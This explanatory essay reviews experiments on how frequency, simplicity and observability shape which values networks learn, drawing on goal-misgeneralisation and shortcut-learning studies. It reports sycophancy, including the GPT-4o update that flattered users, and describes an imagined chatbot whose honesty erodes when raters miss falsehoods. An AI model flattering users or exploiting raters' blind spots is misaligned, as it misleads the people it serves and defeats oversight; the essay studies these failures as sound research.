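# Controlled experiments on how frequency, simplicity and observability decide which trained values an AI learns

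## What would it mean for one value to be learned before another?

An AI system trained on examples or rewards may learn some of the values its developers intended but not others. To find out why, researchers run controlled experiments in which they train several networks under conditions that differ in one respect, then compare the networks' choices. In these experiments, a value is a consistent pattern in a trained system's choices, measured in situations where different patterns would lead to different choices. The term doesn't imply feelings or an inner life. The experiments test the hypothesis that three properties of a value help determine whether a network learns it: how often the value matters in training, how simple it is for the network to represent, and whether the training process can detect a violation.

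Suppose a company trains an AI assistant on a few thousand sample answers, all of which are honest and also please the person who asked. The assistant might learn to say what is true, or it might equally learn to say what the user would like to hear. Pleasing the user is then a rival value, meaning one that recommends the same acts as the intended value in training but different acts elsewhere. The two values recommend different answers when, for example, someone asks about a bad cake they baked. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on this kind of case. A baker asks how the cake tasted, the speaker privately rates it from one to five stars, and the model picks one of eight things the speaker could say. In an earlier study, when people tried to be both informative and kind about a one-star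 cake, they leaned towards phrases like "not amazing".

Something close to this happened in a commercial product. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and three days later began to withdraw it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model "aimed to please the user", to the point of validating doubts and fuelling anger. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the changes had weakened its primary reward signal. A thumbs-up records that the user liked an answer, which tracks the truth only as far as the user already knew it.

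### Why training data leave the value open

A neural network uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn inputs into outputs. Gradient descent is the usual way to set them. A program measures how far the network's output is from the desired output, calculates how each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this many thousands of times.

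Language models are trained in stages. In pre-training, the network learns to predict what comes next in books, articles, code and forum threads. This produces a base model. Fine-tuning trains that network further on a smaller, chosen set of data. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs an instruction with a good response, and gradient descent makes that response more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model acts without an example response to copy, a person or program scores the act, and training makes high-scoring acts more probable. Preference optimisation, a common last stage, trains the model on pairs of answers in which somebody has marked one as better.

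These methods reduce error or raise reward on the training cases. They don't write a value directly into the weights, so any setting of the weights that performs equally well on those cases is an equally good solution. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the general problem using two settings of the weights, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, that both perform well on the training data but differ on later data. Which one training reaches depends on chance, such as the random starting weights, and on the network's inductive biases, meaning its tendency to reach some solutions more readily than others.

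Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system learns the unintended setting but remains competent, so it capably pursues the wrong goal in new situations even though training rewarded the right one. The standard example is a game-playing agent that runs past a coin to the end of the level because the coin was always at the end in training. An agent that walks into a wall and stops doesn't qualify, because it is no longer competent. Shah and colleagues infer the goal from behaviour, and their definition does not require the network to contain any representation of a goal or "desire" to pursue it.

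One might hope that more data would cure the problem. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, give a reason to doubt it, drawn from singular learning theory, the mathematician Sumio Watanabe's statistics of models in which many settings of the weights fit equally well. Call the simple, unintended solution $U$ and the complex, intended one $V$. From the approximation they cite, the degree to which $n$ training examples favour $U$ over $V$ is roughly

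$$\log\frac{p(U)}{p(V)} \approx n(\ell_V-\ell_U) + (\lambda_V-\lambda_U)\log n$$

Here $\ell$ is a solution's average error per example and $\lambda$ measures its complexity, so $\lambda_V$ is larger than $\lambda_U$. If the two solutions behave identically on every training example, their errors are equal and the first term vanishes, leaving the second term, which favours the simple solution $U$ slightly more with every example added. Only disambiguating cases, in which the intended value and its rival lead to different acts, can make the first term count against $U$. If they do, the intended solution is eventually favoured, because the first term grows in proportion to $n$ and the second only in proportion to $\log n$.

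Suppose, for illustration, that the complexity gap is 10 and the simple value adds one unit of error on each disambiguating case. If one example in a hundred disambiguates, the intended value overtakes the simple one at about 9,100 examples, 91 of them disambiguating. If one in a thousand does, it takes about 117,000 examples, 117 of them disambiguating. On this formula, the number of disambiguating cases matters far more than their share. The formula holds only for large $n$, and it describes Bayesian inference, which weighs all settings of the weights at once. Gradient descent instead follows a single path through them, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues treat the step from Bayesian inference to gradient descent as a hypothesis.

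### Frequency, simplicity and observability

Frequency is how often a value bears on what training rewards or imitates, measured either as a share of the examples or as a count. A new waiter who hears about manners at every table and about nut allergies once a month will probably get the manners right sooner. Honesty bears on all of the assistant's sample answers above, so its frequency is 100 percent, but it conflicts with pleasing in none of them, and an experiment has to report both numbers.

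Simplicity is how little a given network must change or encode to represent a value. "Take your shoes off at the door" is a simpler house rule than "be a considerate guest". Human intuition is a poor guide to what is simple for a network. The 2026 essay *What Values May an AI Learn?* gives the example of love, which feels simple to people but may be complex for an AI to learn to value. Simplicity also depends on what the network has already learned. A language model trained on millions of pages about honesty starts with material that a network with random weights lacks, so a claim about simplicity needs to specify the network and the measure.

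Observability is how reliably the person, program or other model assigning the reward can tell whether the system followed the value. For example, a parent can see at a glance whether a child has cleared her plate, but it is harder to tell whether she brushed her teeth behind a closed door.

*What Values May an AI Learn?* uses an imagined chatbot to show how poor observability could weaken a learned value. One component of the chatbot, the critic, learns to predict reward and thereby steers what the chatbot outputs. Suppose the critic has learned an honesty pattern that predicts low reward whenever a draft answer departs from what the system represents as true. If the chatbot gives a false answer and the human rater does not notice, the reward is high. The prediction was wrong, so gradient descent weakens the honesty pattern. A pattern that compares the draft with what the *user* believes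 would not have made this mistake. The essay judges the two comparisons to be about equally complex, so simplicity does not protect honesty, and the better predictor of reward replaces it. This is an argument about an imagined system, and the essay cautions that its critic starts from nothing, while present language models start from human text, which probably helps explain why they are mostly nice.

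Cases of low observability also may not fit the definition of goal misgeneralisation, which requires correct feedback during training. A rater who rewards a pleasing falsehood has given incorrect feedback, and Shah and colleagues would class the resulting behaviour as a flaw in the specification. A rater who cannot tell whether an answer is true, and so gives no score, leaves a gap in the data instead. Researchers who lower observability in an experiment need to report whether they produced incorrect feedback or missing feedback.

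### Earliest, strongest or widest

"Frequent values are learned first" can mean at least three things, and each calls for a different measurement.

Learning one value before another can mean that it appears earlier in training. To test this, researchers save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, and examine each one. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, did this with 550 questions on contested topics, using GPT-4o to classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. During supervised fine-tuning on a set of real chatbot conversations, one small Llama model's average probability of taking a neutral stance on immigration rose by 38 percentage points. That probability came within the margin of error of its peak after 9 percent of the training steps. Murthy and colleagues likewise found the largest shifts between informative and kind speech in the first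 quarter of preference training.

Learning one value before another can also mean that the first is stronger, in that it prevails when the two conflict at the end of training. This is best measured with a conflict test, which includes only cases where the candidate values disagree. A value learned early does not necessarily win such a test. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) took models that had acquired compassion for animals in mid-training, a stage between pre-training and the final fine-tuning, and trained them further on either coding or general helpfulness. Both groups had acquired compassion equally early, but on the English items of an animal-compassion test, the models trained on coding scored 32 percentage points higher than those trained on helpfulness.

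Even "strength" may be too coarse a term. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) follows 29 model lineages and measures how much a model gives way to a user's opinion separately from which questions it gives way on. The amount rose in some lineages and fell in others. The pattern across questions formed almost entirely after pre-training. On a similarity scale where the released model's pattern scores 1, the median base model's pattern scored 0.03.

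The third meaning is reach, or how widely the system applies the value in situations unlike those in training. An assistant could learn honesty early, hold to it firmly when it conflicts with pleasing people, and still apply it only to questions about cakes. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) measures reach directly by training models on one value at a time and recording how far each transfers to the others. A value can be learned early, win conflicts with other values, or apply widely, in any combination, and a result about one of these is weak evidence about the other two.

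### Hubinger's proposal and Shah's objection

The idea of testing which of several possible values an AI learns goes back to September 2019, when Evan Hubinger, who had worked on the question at OpenAI, published *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*. Inner alignment is the problem of whether the objective a network ends up pursuing matches the one that training rewarded. Hubinger proposed training an agent in an environment where several simple, obvious objectives would explain the reward equally well, then testing it in environments where those objectives would lead to different behavior.

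Later that month Hubinger developed the idea in a longer proposal. An agent learns to reach the end of small mazes, where a green arrow always marks the end. The experimenter then places it in a larger maze with the arrow somewhere else. The agent may get lost, go to the end, or travel competently to the arrow. Hubinger predicted that models would favour proxies (stand-ins for the true objective) that are easier for the model to optimise for and simpler to specify in terms of its input. He called these predictions "just hypotheses", and to test them he wanted an environment with some proxies that had these properties and some that didn't. He also warned that the result could be trivial, because if two rewards are identical in training, it is unsurprising when the agent follows the unintended one.

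In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) later built a version of the maze with cheese in place of the arrow. They also extended the list of predictions. They suggested that a proxy may be easier to learn because it uses simpler features or because it is "denser", which in reinforcement learning means that reward comes more often along the way. Density in this sense is close to frequency. Neither list includes observability, probably because the program that gives out the reward in a video game can check every coin.

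In the comments on Hubinger's proposal, Rohin Shah, then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, doubted that the question was worth much effort. He argued that so many objectives fit any training process that ordinary training will almost inevitably produce a wrong one, and that knowing which wrong one helps little. He granted that the work might produce unexpected insights but thought other research would be more useful.

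A rule that predicts wrong values would be very useful, though a list of them would not be much use. Hubinger wanted to know which proxies models favour because that would show how best to push models towards the intended goal. If networks reliably favour values that are frequent, simple and visible, a designer can work out which other value a network might learn instead of the intended one, and add training cases that separate the two. Shah and colleagues reported in 2022 that more varied training corrected one of their misgeneralising agents. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues add that most current alignment techniques work by shaping the training data, so people who use them already depend on assumptions about how data affect generalisation.

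Part of the objection still holds. A designer can add cases that separate the intended value from a rival only if somebody has thought of that rival, and Hubinger conceded in a footnote that a sufficiently complex environment would contain more proxies than anyone could test. A rule about simplicity or frequency narrows the search for rivals but doesn't guarantee that all of them will be found.

### Why finished models cannot settle the question

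Listing the values that existing models show, and checking whether the common, simple and visible ones are strongest, would take less work than a controlled experiment, but the effects of these properties would be hard to separate because they tend to occur together. Politeness matters in nearly every answer an assistant gives, can be largely achieved with a few stock phrases, and takes a rater seconds to check. Admitting uncertainty about an obscure fact matters in far fewer answers, requires some internal estimate of what the model knows, and may be hard to judge for a rater who does not know the fact either. If the finished assistant is always polite but only sometimes candid, any of the three properties could be the reason. This overlap is to be expected, because people who write guidelines and grade answers naturally rely on rules that they can state briefly and check quickly.

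Bhatia and colleagues similarly argue that evaluations of finished models reveal little about why or when a model acquired a value. In their experiments, preference optimisation on standard datasets did little to change the values that supervised fine-tuning had put in place, at least partly because the preferred and rejected answers in those datasets hardly differed in the values they expressed. When the researchers built synthetic pairs with a clear contrast, preference optimisation did reshape the models' values, by different amounts depending on the algorithm. The persistence of early values on the standard datasets therefore doesn't show that they resist later training.

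## What must an experiment on learned values contain?

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an assistant will end up honest if honesty and pleasing the user rarely conflict in training. She needs training examples on which the two values recommend the same answer, and a conflict test on which they recommend different answers. She then trains groups of models that differ in only one property, in this case the share of disambiguating cases, which are training examples on which the two values conflict. A manipulation check measures whether that share changed and everything else stayed the same. She also checks competence, because a model that can no longer answer questions properly will look neither honest nor pleasing. Two runs with identical settings can still end differently, so she trains each group from many seeds, the random starting points of training.

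### A training set that leaves the choice open

In the purest design, the candidate values agree on every training example. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, built such training sets from images. They borrowed the idea from the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a clinical test in which people must switch between rules for sorting cards.

An experiment could use a grid with three colours as its rows and three shapes as its columns. The network trains only on the diagonal, which holds red squares (class 1), green ellipses (class 2) and blue triangles (class 3). It can get every training image right by sorting by either colour or shape. The other six cells form the conflict test. A network that puts a red triangle in class 1 is sorting by colour, and one that puts it in class 3 is sorting by shape.

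On the diagonal, every cue (a feature that could indicate the class) appears in every image and predicts the class perfectly. All cues are therefore equally frequent and equally predictive. If the trained networks still favour one cue, the reason must be how easily that kind of network extracts each cue from the pixels.

Scimeca and colleagues score each cue over the whole grid. A network's "unbiased accuracy" for cue $k$ is the average, over all cells, of the probability that it answers with the class which that cue indicates:

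$$A_k=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{c\in G}P(\text{answer in cell }c\text{ is }c_k)$$

Here $G$ is the set of all cells, $|G|$ is their number (nine in the example), and $c_k$ is the class that cue $k$ indicates in cell $c$. A network that sorts only by colour scores 1 for colour and 1/3 for shape, because it matches the shape label only in the three diagonal cells, where the cues agree. A network that guesses at random also scores 1/3 for shape. On the six off-diagonal cells alone, the colour-sorter would score 0 for shape and the guesser would still score 1/3, which is a good reason to leave the diagonal cells out of a conflict test.

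The researchers ran the test on DSprites, a set of simple drawings, with colour, scale, shape and orientation as cues, and on UTKFace, a set of face photographs, with ethnicity, gender and age. They trained three types of network ten times each. On the drawings, all three types relied almost entirely on colour. A plain feedforward network and a vision transformer ignored the other cues, while ResNet20, a convolutional network (the standard type for images), also made some use of scale, shape and orientation, in that order. When the researchers removed colour, the networks relied on scale instead.

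The networks' preferences were weaker on the face photographs. The networks favoured ethnicity, then gender, then age, but no cue fully explained their answers. Scimeca and colleagues suspect that the photographs contained another, unlabelled cue. Low scores for every listed cue suggest that the list is incomplete.

They explain the order by simplicity. For each cue in the drawings, they looked for the smallest version of ResNet20 that could memorise the labels with under 1 percent error. Colour needed about 1,200 weights, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600. For orientation, even the largest version they tried, with 273,000 weights, was not enough. This order matches ResNet20's order of preference exactly, but with only four cues, a random ordering would match one time in 24. Another measurement in the same study gives a slightly different order. The researchers took networks that already sorted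 by one cue, shifted their weights by increasing amounts and retrained them on the diagonal set to see how large a shift would make them sort by something else. By this measure, shape was more robust than scale. Colour also differs from orientation in many ways besides complexity, so the result is a correlation across four cues. An experiment on simplicity would have to make one cue easier or harder to represent while keeping everything else the same.

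### Changing one property, and checking that it changed

A fully ambiguous training set gives a baseline. To study frequency, a researcher adds known amounts of disambiguating cases. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) did this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, using a simulated mouse that earns a reward for reaching cheese in a maze. The rival goal is to reach the top left corner. They call a maze "non-distinguishing" if every best way of pursuing the rival goal is also a best way of pursuing the intended one, as when the cheese lies in the corner. The reverse need not hold, because the definition is meant to capture whether training ever penalises the rival goal. They varied the share of distinguishing mazes from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and added groups trained on no distinguishing mazes and groups trained only on distinguishing mazes.

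Some of the training methods that Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared don't draw mazes at random. A second program, the adversary, searches for mazes in which the agent falls far short of the best possible score and serves those more often. The share of distinguishing mazes the agent trains on therefore differs from the share in the pool, so the researchers recorded which mazes the adversary served. They needed this record to interpret the results, because the adversary raised the share well above the pool's in most conditions, but one version failed to do so in a more complex game with keys and chests.

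A manipulation check should also cover what was supposed to stay the same. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, not counting those in which the red line blocked the way. This looks like a preference for colour over shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, re-examined the same maze and found that its two objects, a red line and a gem, differed in more than colour and shape. The software shrinks each picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, this made the line disappear about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. The line also had a few yellow pixels. An agent can hardly choose a line that is missing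 from its input, so the 89 percent is weak evidence about colour and shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek then built a smaller, five-by-five maze with objects redrawn in pure colours. It had no dead ends, so one object could never block the only path to the other. Their first agent still preferred the gem, as in the original result, although the explanation turned out to be different.

### Lost skill or a different value?

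A bad score on a conflict test can mean that the system learned the rival value or that it stopped working. Shah and colleagues show both failures in one agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a partner that always visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it and was penalised repeatedly, and only this second failure is evidence about the agent's goals.

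To tell an agent that learned the wrong value from one that is incompetent, researchers need a measure on which a competent agent does well whichever value it learned. Ramanauskas and Şimşek counted steps. A trained agent reached one of the two objects in four steps on average, while an agent that moved at random took 96. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used two scores, and an incompetent agent would do badly on both. Agents given ordinary training, with few mazes that distinguished the goals, still earned a high reward where the goals agreed and scored well on the rival goal where they conflicted.

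The preference score also needs a baseline, because an agent heading for one object sometimes steps on the other by accident. Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured this with an invisible object, which an agent heading for the yellow line hit about 20 percent of the time. They therefore count 80 percent as a full preference. One of their agents reached the gem first in 81 percent of the test mazes, in four steps on average, so by this standard it was fully competent and always pursued the gem.

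A conflict test should also let the system choose neither option. Otherwise, an agent that wanders aimlessly looks the same as one that likes both options equally. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, placed agents in mazes with 276 different pairs of objects and separately recorded the episodes that ended after 200 steps with neither object reached. They also checked whether the choices formed a pattern by giving each object a score based on three quarters of an agent's pairings. These scores predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 percent of the remaining pairings.

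Researchers disagree somewhat about which competence has to survive. Langosco and colleagues require only that the agent acts in a goal-directed way and earns little reward. Shah and colleagues also require that the system could have achieved the *intended* goal in the new setting. The stricter rule seems right for experiments on values. It would exclude the mazes in which the line had vanished, and it matters just as much for language models. An assistant that agrees with a user's wrong date for a battle may be trying to please the user, or it may not know the date. Asking the same question without the user's opinion helps show which explanation is correct.

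### One trained model is one observation

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained their agent 100 times, changing only the seed, which set the initial weights and the training mazes, and tested every agent on the same 1,000 new mazes. Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, but several competent ones had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents preferred the line. A reader who saw only those agents would have concluded that networks favour shape. Changing only the seed could produce two equally skilled agents that pursued different objects.

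The experimenters attribute this to the agents receiving each picture as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is red plus green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either channel, and the random seed determines which. An agent that relies on the green channel will go for a green line, whatever its shape. In a second group of 100 agents, trained on black backgrounds, the preference for green over red accounted for 56 percent of the variation in the choice between gem and red line. Many of the agents had learned something closer to "whatever is bright in the green channel" than to the experimenters' categories of "colour" and "shape".

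One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so shape seems to have had some influence. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents on a red line against a black background, where only one colour channel carries any information, and expected no misgeneralisation. When these agents chose between a yellow line and a red gem, they split about evenly, which the researchers say they can't explain.

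To look for rare cases, the researchers trained another 512 agents on a white line. Only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. With the five groups of 100 agents, the study covers 1,012 agents and more than 10 million test episodes. An experiment with ten seeds would have about a 2 percent chance of including a case that occurs once in 512 runs.

For a claim about what a training method produces, the sample size is the number of agents, even if the experiment records ten million episodes. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, uses the term pseudoreplication for counting related measurements as if they were independent. To avoid this, it recommends summarising each run in one number and comparing those numbers. It recommends at least ten seeds and describes thirty as comfortable.

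The arithmetic shows why extra test questions help so little. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) separates variation between runs from variation between test items. Suppose $R$ runs each answer $m$ questions, $p$ is the average rate of choosing the intended value, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds. If the runs answer different questions, the variance of the average is roughly

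$$\frac{\sigma^2}{R}+\frac{p(1-p)}{Rm}$$

If $\sigma$ is 20 percentage points and $p$ is one half, a single model that answers 1,000 questions gives an estimate with a standard error of about 20 points. Asking it a million questions would leave the standard error at about 20 points, because more questions shrink only the second term. Using ten models with 1,000 questions each reduces it to about 6 points.

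Language models vary between seeds as well. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, a 2026 paper on fine-tuning, repeats one training recipe with new seeds and tests each resulting model on the same 1,000 items. A test of that size has a sampling error of about 3.4 percentage points either way, and the variation between runs was roughly twice as large. Ramanauskas and Şimşek point to 25 copies of BERT, an early language model, that differed only in seed. On a test of stereotyped links between occupation and gender, the correlations ranged from about 0.2 to 0.7.

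Repeated runs take a lot of computing time, however. A maze run took Ramanauskas and Şimşek 40 hours of processor time before they simplified the environment and 40 minutes afterwards. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, a 2025 study of cognitive biases in language models, notes that comparisons across seeds are rare for large models because fine-tuning costs so much, and uses only three seeds itself.

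Most such experiments also fine-tune copies of one pre-trained model, so they include only one pre-training run. That is fine for a claim about fine-tuning that model, but a claim about language models in general also needs several pre-training runs. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) offers a statistical method that treats the pre-training seed, the fine-tuning seed and the limited supply of test questions as separate sources of uncertainty.

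Brown and Young's results show why the number of seeds matters. Their agents tended to follow shape more than colour, unlike those of Scimeca and colleagues and of Langosco and colleagues. They trained 298 agents, each with its own training history and a single seed. For agents trained on one object without distractors, the comparison between shape and colour uses only twelve agents, one for each combination of three colours and four shapes. Brown and Young argue that the many related combinations partly make up for the missing seeds. That is reasonable for the broad contrast between shape and colour, which draws on all twelve agents. Their finding that a cross is the most influential feature is less well supported, because only three of the twelve trained on a cross.

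## What do studies of shortcut learning contribute?

The cues that Scimeca and colleagues compared differ in many ways besides simplicity. Researchers who study shortcut learning have built datasets in which they can make a feature easier or harder to use while keeping it equally informative. Shortcut learning is reliance on an easy feature that works on the training data but fails when conditions change. Texture is a typical shortcut. An image classifier that relies on skin texture to identify animals does well on ordinary photographs but might mistake a wrinkly, hairless cat for an elephant.

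In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) built a program that generates training examples and sets each feature's predictivity and availability separately, following two studies from 2020 that had already varied both. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the correct training answer. Availability is how easily a network can extract and use the feature, apart from its predictivity. The paper defines availability by its effect, as whatever makes a network use a feature more than statistics alone would justify. That definition alone is circular, because it uses availability to explain why a network relies on a feature, but infers availability from that reliance. The experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter sets availability before any network trains.

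### A dataset with two adjustable features

Their generator starts each example by picking a class $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$. It then draws two hidden numbers, $z_s$ for the shortcut feature and $z_c$ for the core feature, which plays the part of the intended one. The numbers come from bell curves whose centres lie on opposite sides of zero for the two classes:

$$\begin{pmatrix} z_s\\ z_c\end{pmatrix}\Big|\;y\;\sim\;\mathcal N\left(\begin{pmatrix} y\mu_s\\ y\mu_c\end{pmatrix},\begin{pmatrix}1&\sigma_{sc}\\ \sigma_{sc}&1\end{pmatrix}\right)$$

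A positive number points to class $+1$ and a negative number to class $-1$. The predictivity $\rho_i$ of feature $i$ is the probability that it points to the right class, and the experimenter sets it by moving the centres away from zero:

$$\rho_i=P\big(y=\operatorname{sign}(z_i)\big),\qquad \mu_i=\sqrt2\,\operatorname{erf}^{-1}(2\rho_i-1)$$

Here $\operatorname{erf}$ is the error function, which gives areas under a bell curve. A predictivity of 0.9 requires $\mu=1.28$, and 0.85 requires $\mu=1.04$.

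The covariance $\sigma_{sc}$ makes the two features rise and fall together within a class. Hermann and colleagues mostly set it to 0.6. At that value, if both features have a predictivity of 0.9, they indicate different classes in about 12 percent of the examples. If the shortcut's predictivity drops to 0.85, they disagree in about 15 percent, and the core feature indicates the correct class in two thirds of those. A training set of 3,200 examples therefore contains several hundred that disambiguate the two features.

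Next the generator hides the two numbers in a list of 100 numbers, which is all that the network receives. It gives each feature its own random direction $w_i$ in this 100-dimensional space and writes the feature along it:

$$e_i=\alpha_i\,w_i\,z_i$$

The factor $\alpha_i$ is the amplification, and only the ratio $\alpha_s/\alpha_c$ matters. Doubling $\alpha_i$ leaves the content unchanged, like printing the same sentence in larger type. Copying a feature into more of the input has the same effect, so amplification covers both size and repetition.

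The nesting level $\eta_i$ is the number of random layers the generator passes $e_i$ through. Each layer mixes the 100 numbers and applies tanh, a nonlinear function, to the results. A network can still recover the feature, but more layers make this harder because it has more steps to undo. With $\eta_i=0$, $e_i$ is unchanged. The generator then adds the two embedded features to make the input.

### Reliance beyond the optimum

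To see which feature a trained network uses, Hermann and colleagues test it on 900 probes, which form a grid of 30 values of $z_s$ by 30 values of $z_c$. The grid includes combinations that are rare in training, such as a strongly positive shortcut with a strongly negative core. The network's reliance on the shortcut is

$$\text{reliance}=\frac2n\left(\Big|\sum_i \hat y_i\operatorname{sign}(z_{s,i})\Big|-\Big|\sum_i \hat y_i\operatorname{sign}(z_{c,i})\Big|\right)$$

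where $n$ is the number of probes and $\hat y_i$ is the network's decision on probe $i$, coded as 1 or 0. A network that uses only the shortcut scores $+1$, one that uses only the core feature scores $-1$, and one that uses both equally scores 0.

Reliance alone can't show that anything has gone wrong. Both features carry information about the class, so even a perfect statistician would use both. The researchers therefore fit an optimal classifier to the same data by linear discriminant analysis, a standard method that finds the best straight boundary between two bell-shaped clouds of points. They subtract its score:

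$$\text{shortcut bias}=\text{reliance}_{\text{model}}-\text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}}$$

Subtracting the optimal classifier's reliance can change whether a network counts as biased. When both features have a predictivity of 0.9, the optimal classifier weighs them equally and its reliance is 0. When the shortcut's predictivity is 0.85 instead, the optimal classifier gives the core feature about two and a half times the shortcut's weight, so its reliance is about $-0.67$. A network that uses both features equally therefore has no bias in the first dataset and a bias of about 0.67 in the second. Similarly, if an assistant gives some weight to pleasing users, and pleasing answers earned reward more often in training, then some of that weight is optimal for the training data. Only the excess needs to be explained by simplicity or ease.

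Bias has a drawback too, because a network with a positive bias doesn't necessarily follow the shortcut more often than the core feature when the two conflict. At a shortcut predictivity of 0.85, a network with a bias of 0.5 has a reliance of about $-0.17$, so it follows the core feature in most conflicts. An experiment on which value prevails has to report reliance as well as bias.

### When the more available feature wins

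In the main experiment, Hermann and colleagues kept the core feature's predictivity at 0.9 and varied the shortcut's predictivity and relative amplification. They trained a network with eight hidden layers of 128 units on 3,200 examples and averaged the bias over ten runs. When the two features were equally predictive, the networks favoured the more available one. When the shortcut was amplified enough, the networks favoured it even if it was less predictive than the core feature. Covariances of 0.4 and 0.8 gave similar results.

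The bias also depended on the kind of network. When the shortcut was amplified 64 times and its predictivity was 0.85, deeper networks had a larger bias. The researchers also compared activation functions, the curves that a network applies to the sums it computes in each layer. Linear networks, which have no such curve, were relatively unbiased, but a single hidden layer with ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, was enough to produce a bias. Claims about availability, like claims about simplicity, therefore need to be made about a specific kind of network.

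In a separate test of nesting, the researchers amplified the two features equally but passed only the core feature through random layers. The networks favoured the other, shallower feature. Nesting is the closest of the manipulations to a change in simplicity, because it changes how much a network must compute rather than how large the feature is, but the test used only three runs per setting.

Hermann and colleagues then put the same hidden numbers into pictures. A circle represented the shortcut and a square represented the core feature, and each feature's value set the colour of its shape. They defined availability as the shape's size in pixels and enlarged the circle to as much as five times its original area. As the circle grew, ResNet18, a convolutional network, relied on it more. When the circle was four times the size of the square, this bias persisted even if the circle was less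 predictive than the square. This may help explain why classifiers often rely on the background of a photograph, which usually covers more pixels than the object in front of it.

They tested that idea on Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures that place land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds. The type of bird had a predictivity of 0.99. As the researchers raised the predictivity of the background, accuracy on pictures where bird and background disagreed fell much further than it would have for an optimal classifier. They concluded that the background must be more available. That inference alone would rely on the circular definition again, but they also changed the backgrounds directly. When they removed patches of the background or turned it grey, the networks relied on the bird more often. They did at least 500 training runs for each type of change. Enlarging the bird had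 the same effect, but this is weaker evidence than removing patches because it changes both features at once.

### Simplicity before availability

The two studies from 2020 described ease in terms of difficulty or simplicity. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tested whether the features a network will favour can be identified before training. They passed 100,000 pictures, made from ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, through networks with random weights and trained a linear decoder to read each feature from the networks' internal activity. Colour was easiest to decode, then shape, then texture. When they trained networks on pictures in which two features predicted the label perfectly, the order was the same: the networks represented colour more strongly than shape, and shape more strongly than texture. In some cases the less strongly represented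 feature became harder to decode than it had been before training, even though it predicted the label perfectly.

The same study also tested whether networks would rely on an easy feature over a more predictive hard one. Each input was a row of 32 ones and zeros. A network could compute the easy feature as a weighted sum of half of these digits. The hard feature required an exclusive-or, which depends on whether inputs differ and can't be computed by a single weighted sum. Hermann and Lampinen kept the hard feature's predictivity at 0.9 and varied the easy feature's. At 0.8, the networks already relied more on the easy feature. The experiment used five runs per condition and only 256 training examples, so the predictivity at which networks start to favor the easy feature may be different with larger datasets.

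They also found that pairs of networks trained to recognise shape had internal representations with an average similarity of 0.62, compared with only 0.41 for pairs trained on the harder texture task. If complex values behave the same way, researchers who study them will need to train with more seeds to get a stable answer.

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) defined simplicity more exactly. (The lead author is Harshay Shah, not the Rohin Shah who worked on goal misgeneralisation.) Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to find simple solutions. Shah and colleagues measure a feature's complexity by the fewest straight pieces needed in a boundary to separate the classes as well as possible using that feature alone. If all positive examples have high values and all negative examples low ones, one piece is enough. If the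 classes alternate in five bands along the scale, the boundary needs four pieces.

Studies of shortcut learning test whether a network relies on a feature by randomly swapping only that feature's values between examples, which breaks its link to the label. If accuracy falls to 50 percent, the network depended on the feature, and if accuracy doesn't change, the network did not use it. With this test, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues found that networks given one simple feature and up to 249 complex ones, all perfectly predictive, relied on the simple feature alone. The same networks could learn the complex features, since they reached 100 percent accuracy once the researchers removed the simple one.

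Networks still relied only on the simple feature when it allowed at most 95 percent accuracy and every complex feature allowed 100 percent. Fully connected networks of six sizes all scored about 95 percent on new data, and they fell to chance when the simple feature was shuffled. Tuning the learning rate, batch size and other settings didn't help. In a picture version, with a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or a truck, four standard image networks made no use of the photograph, although one of them could classify the photographs alone with 95.4 percent accuracy.

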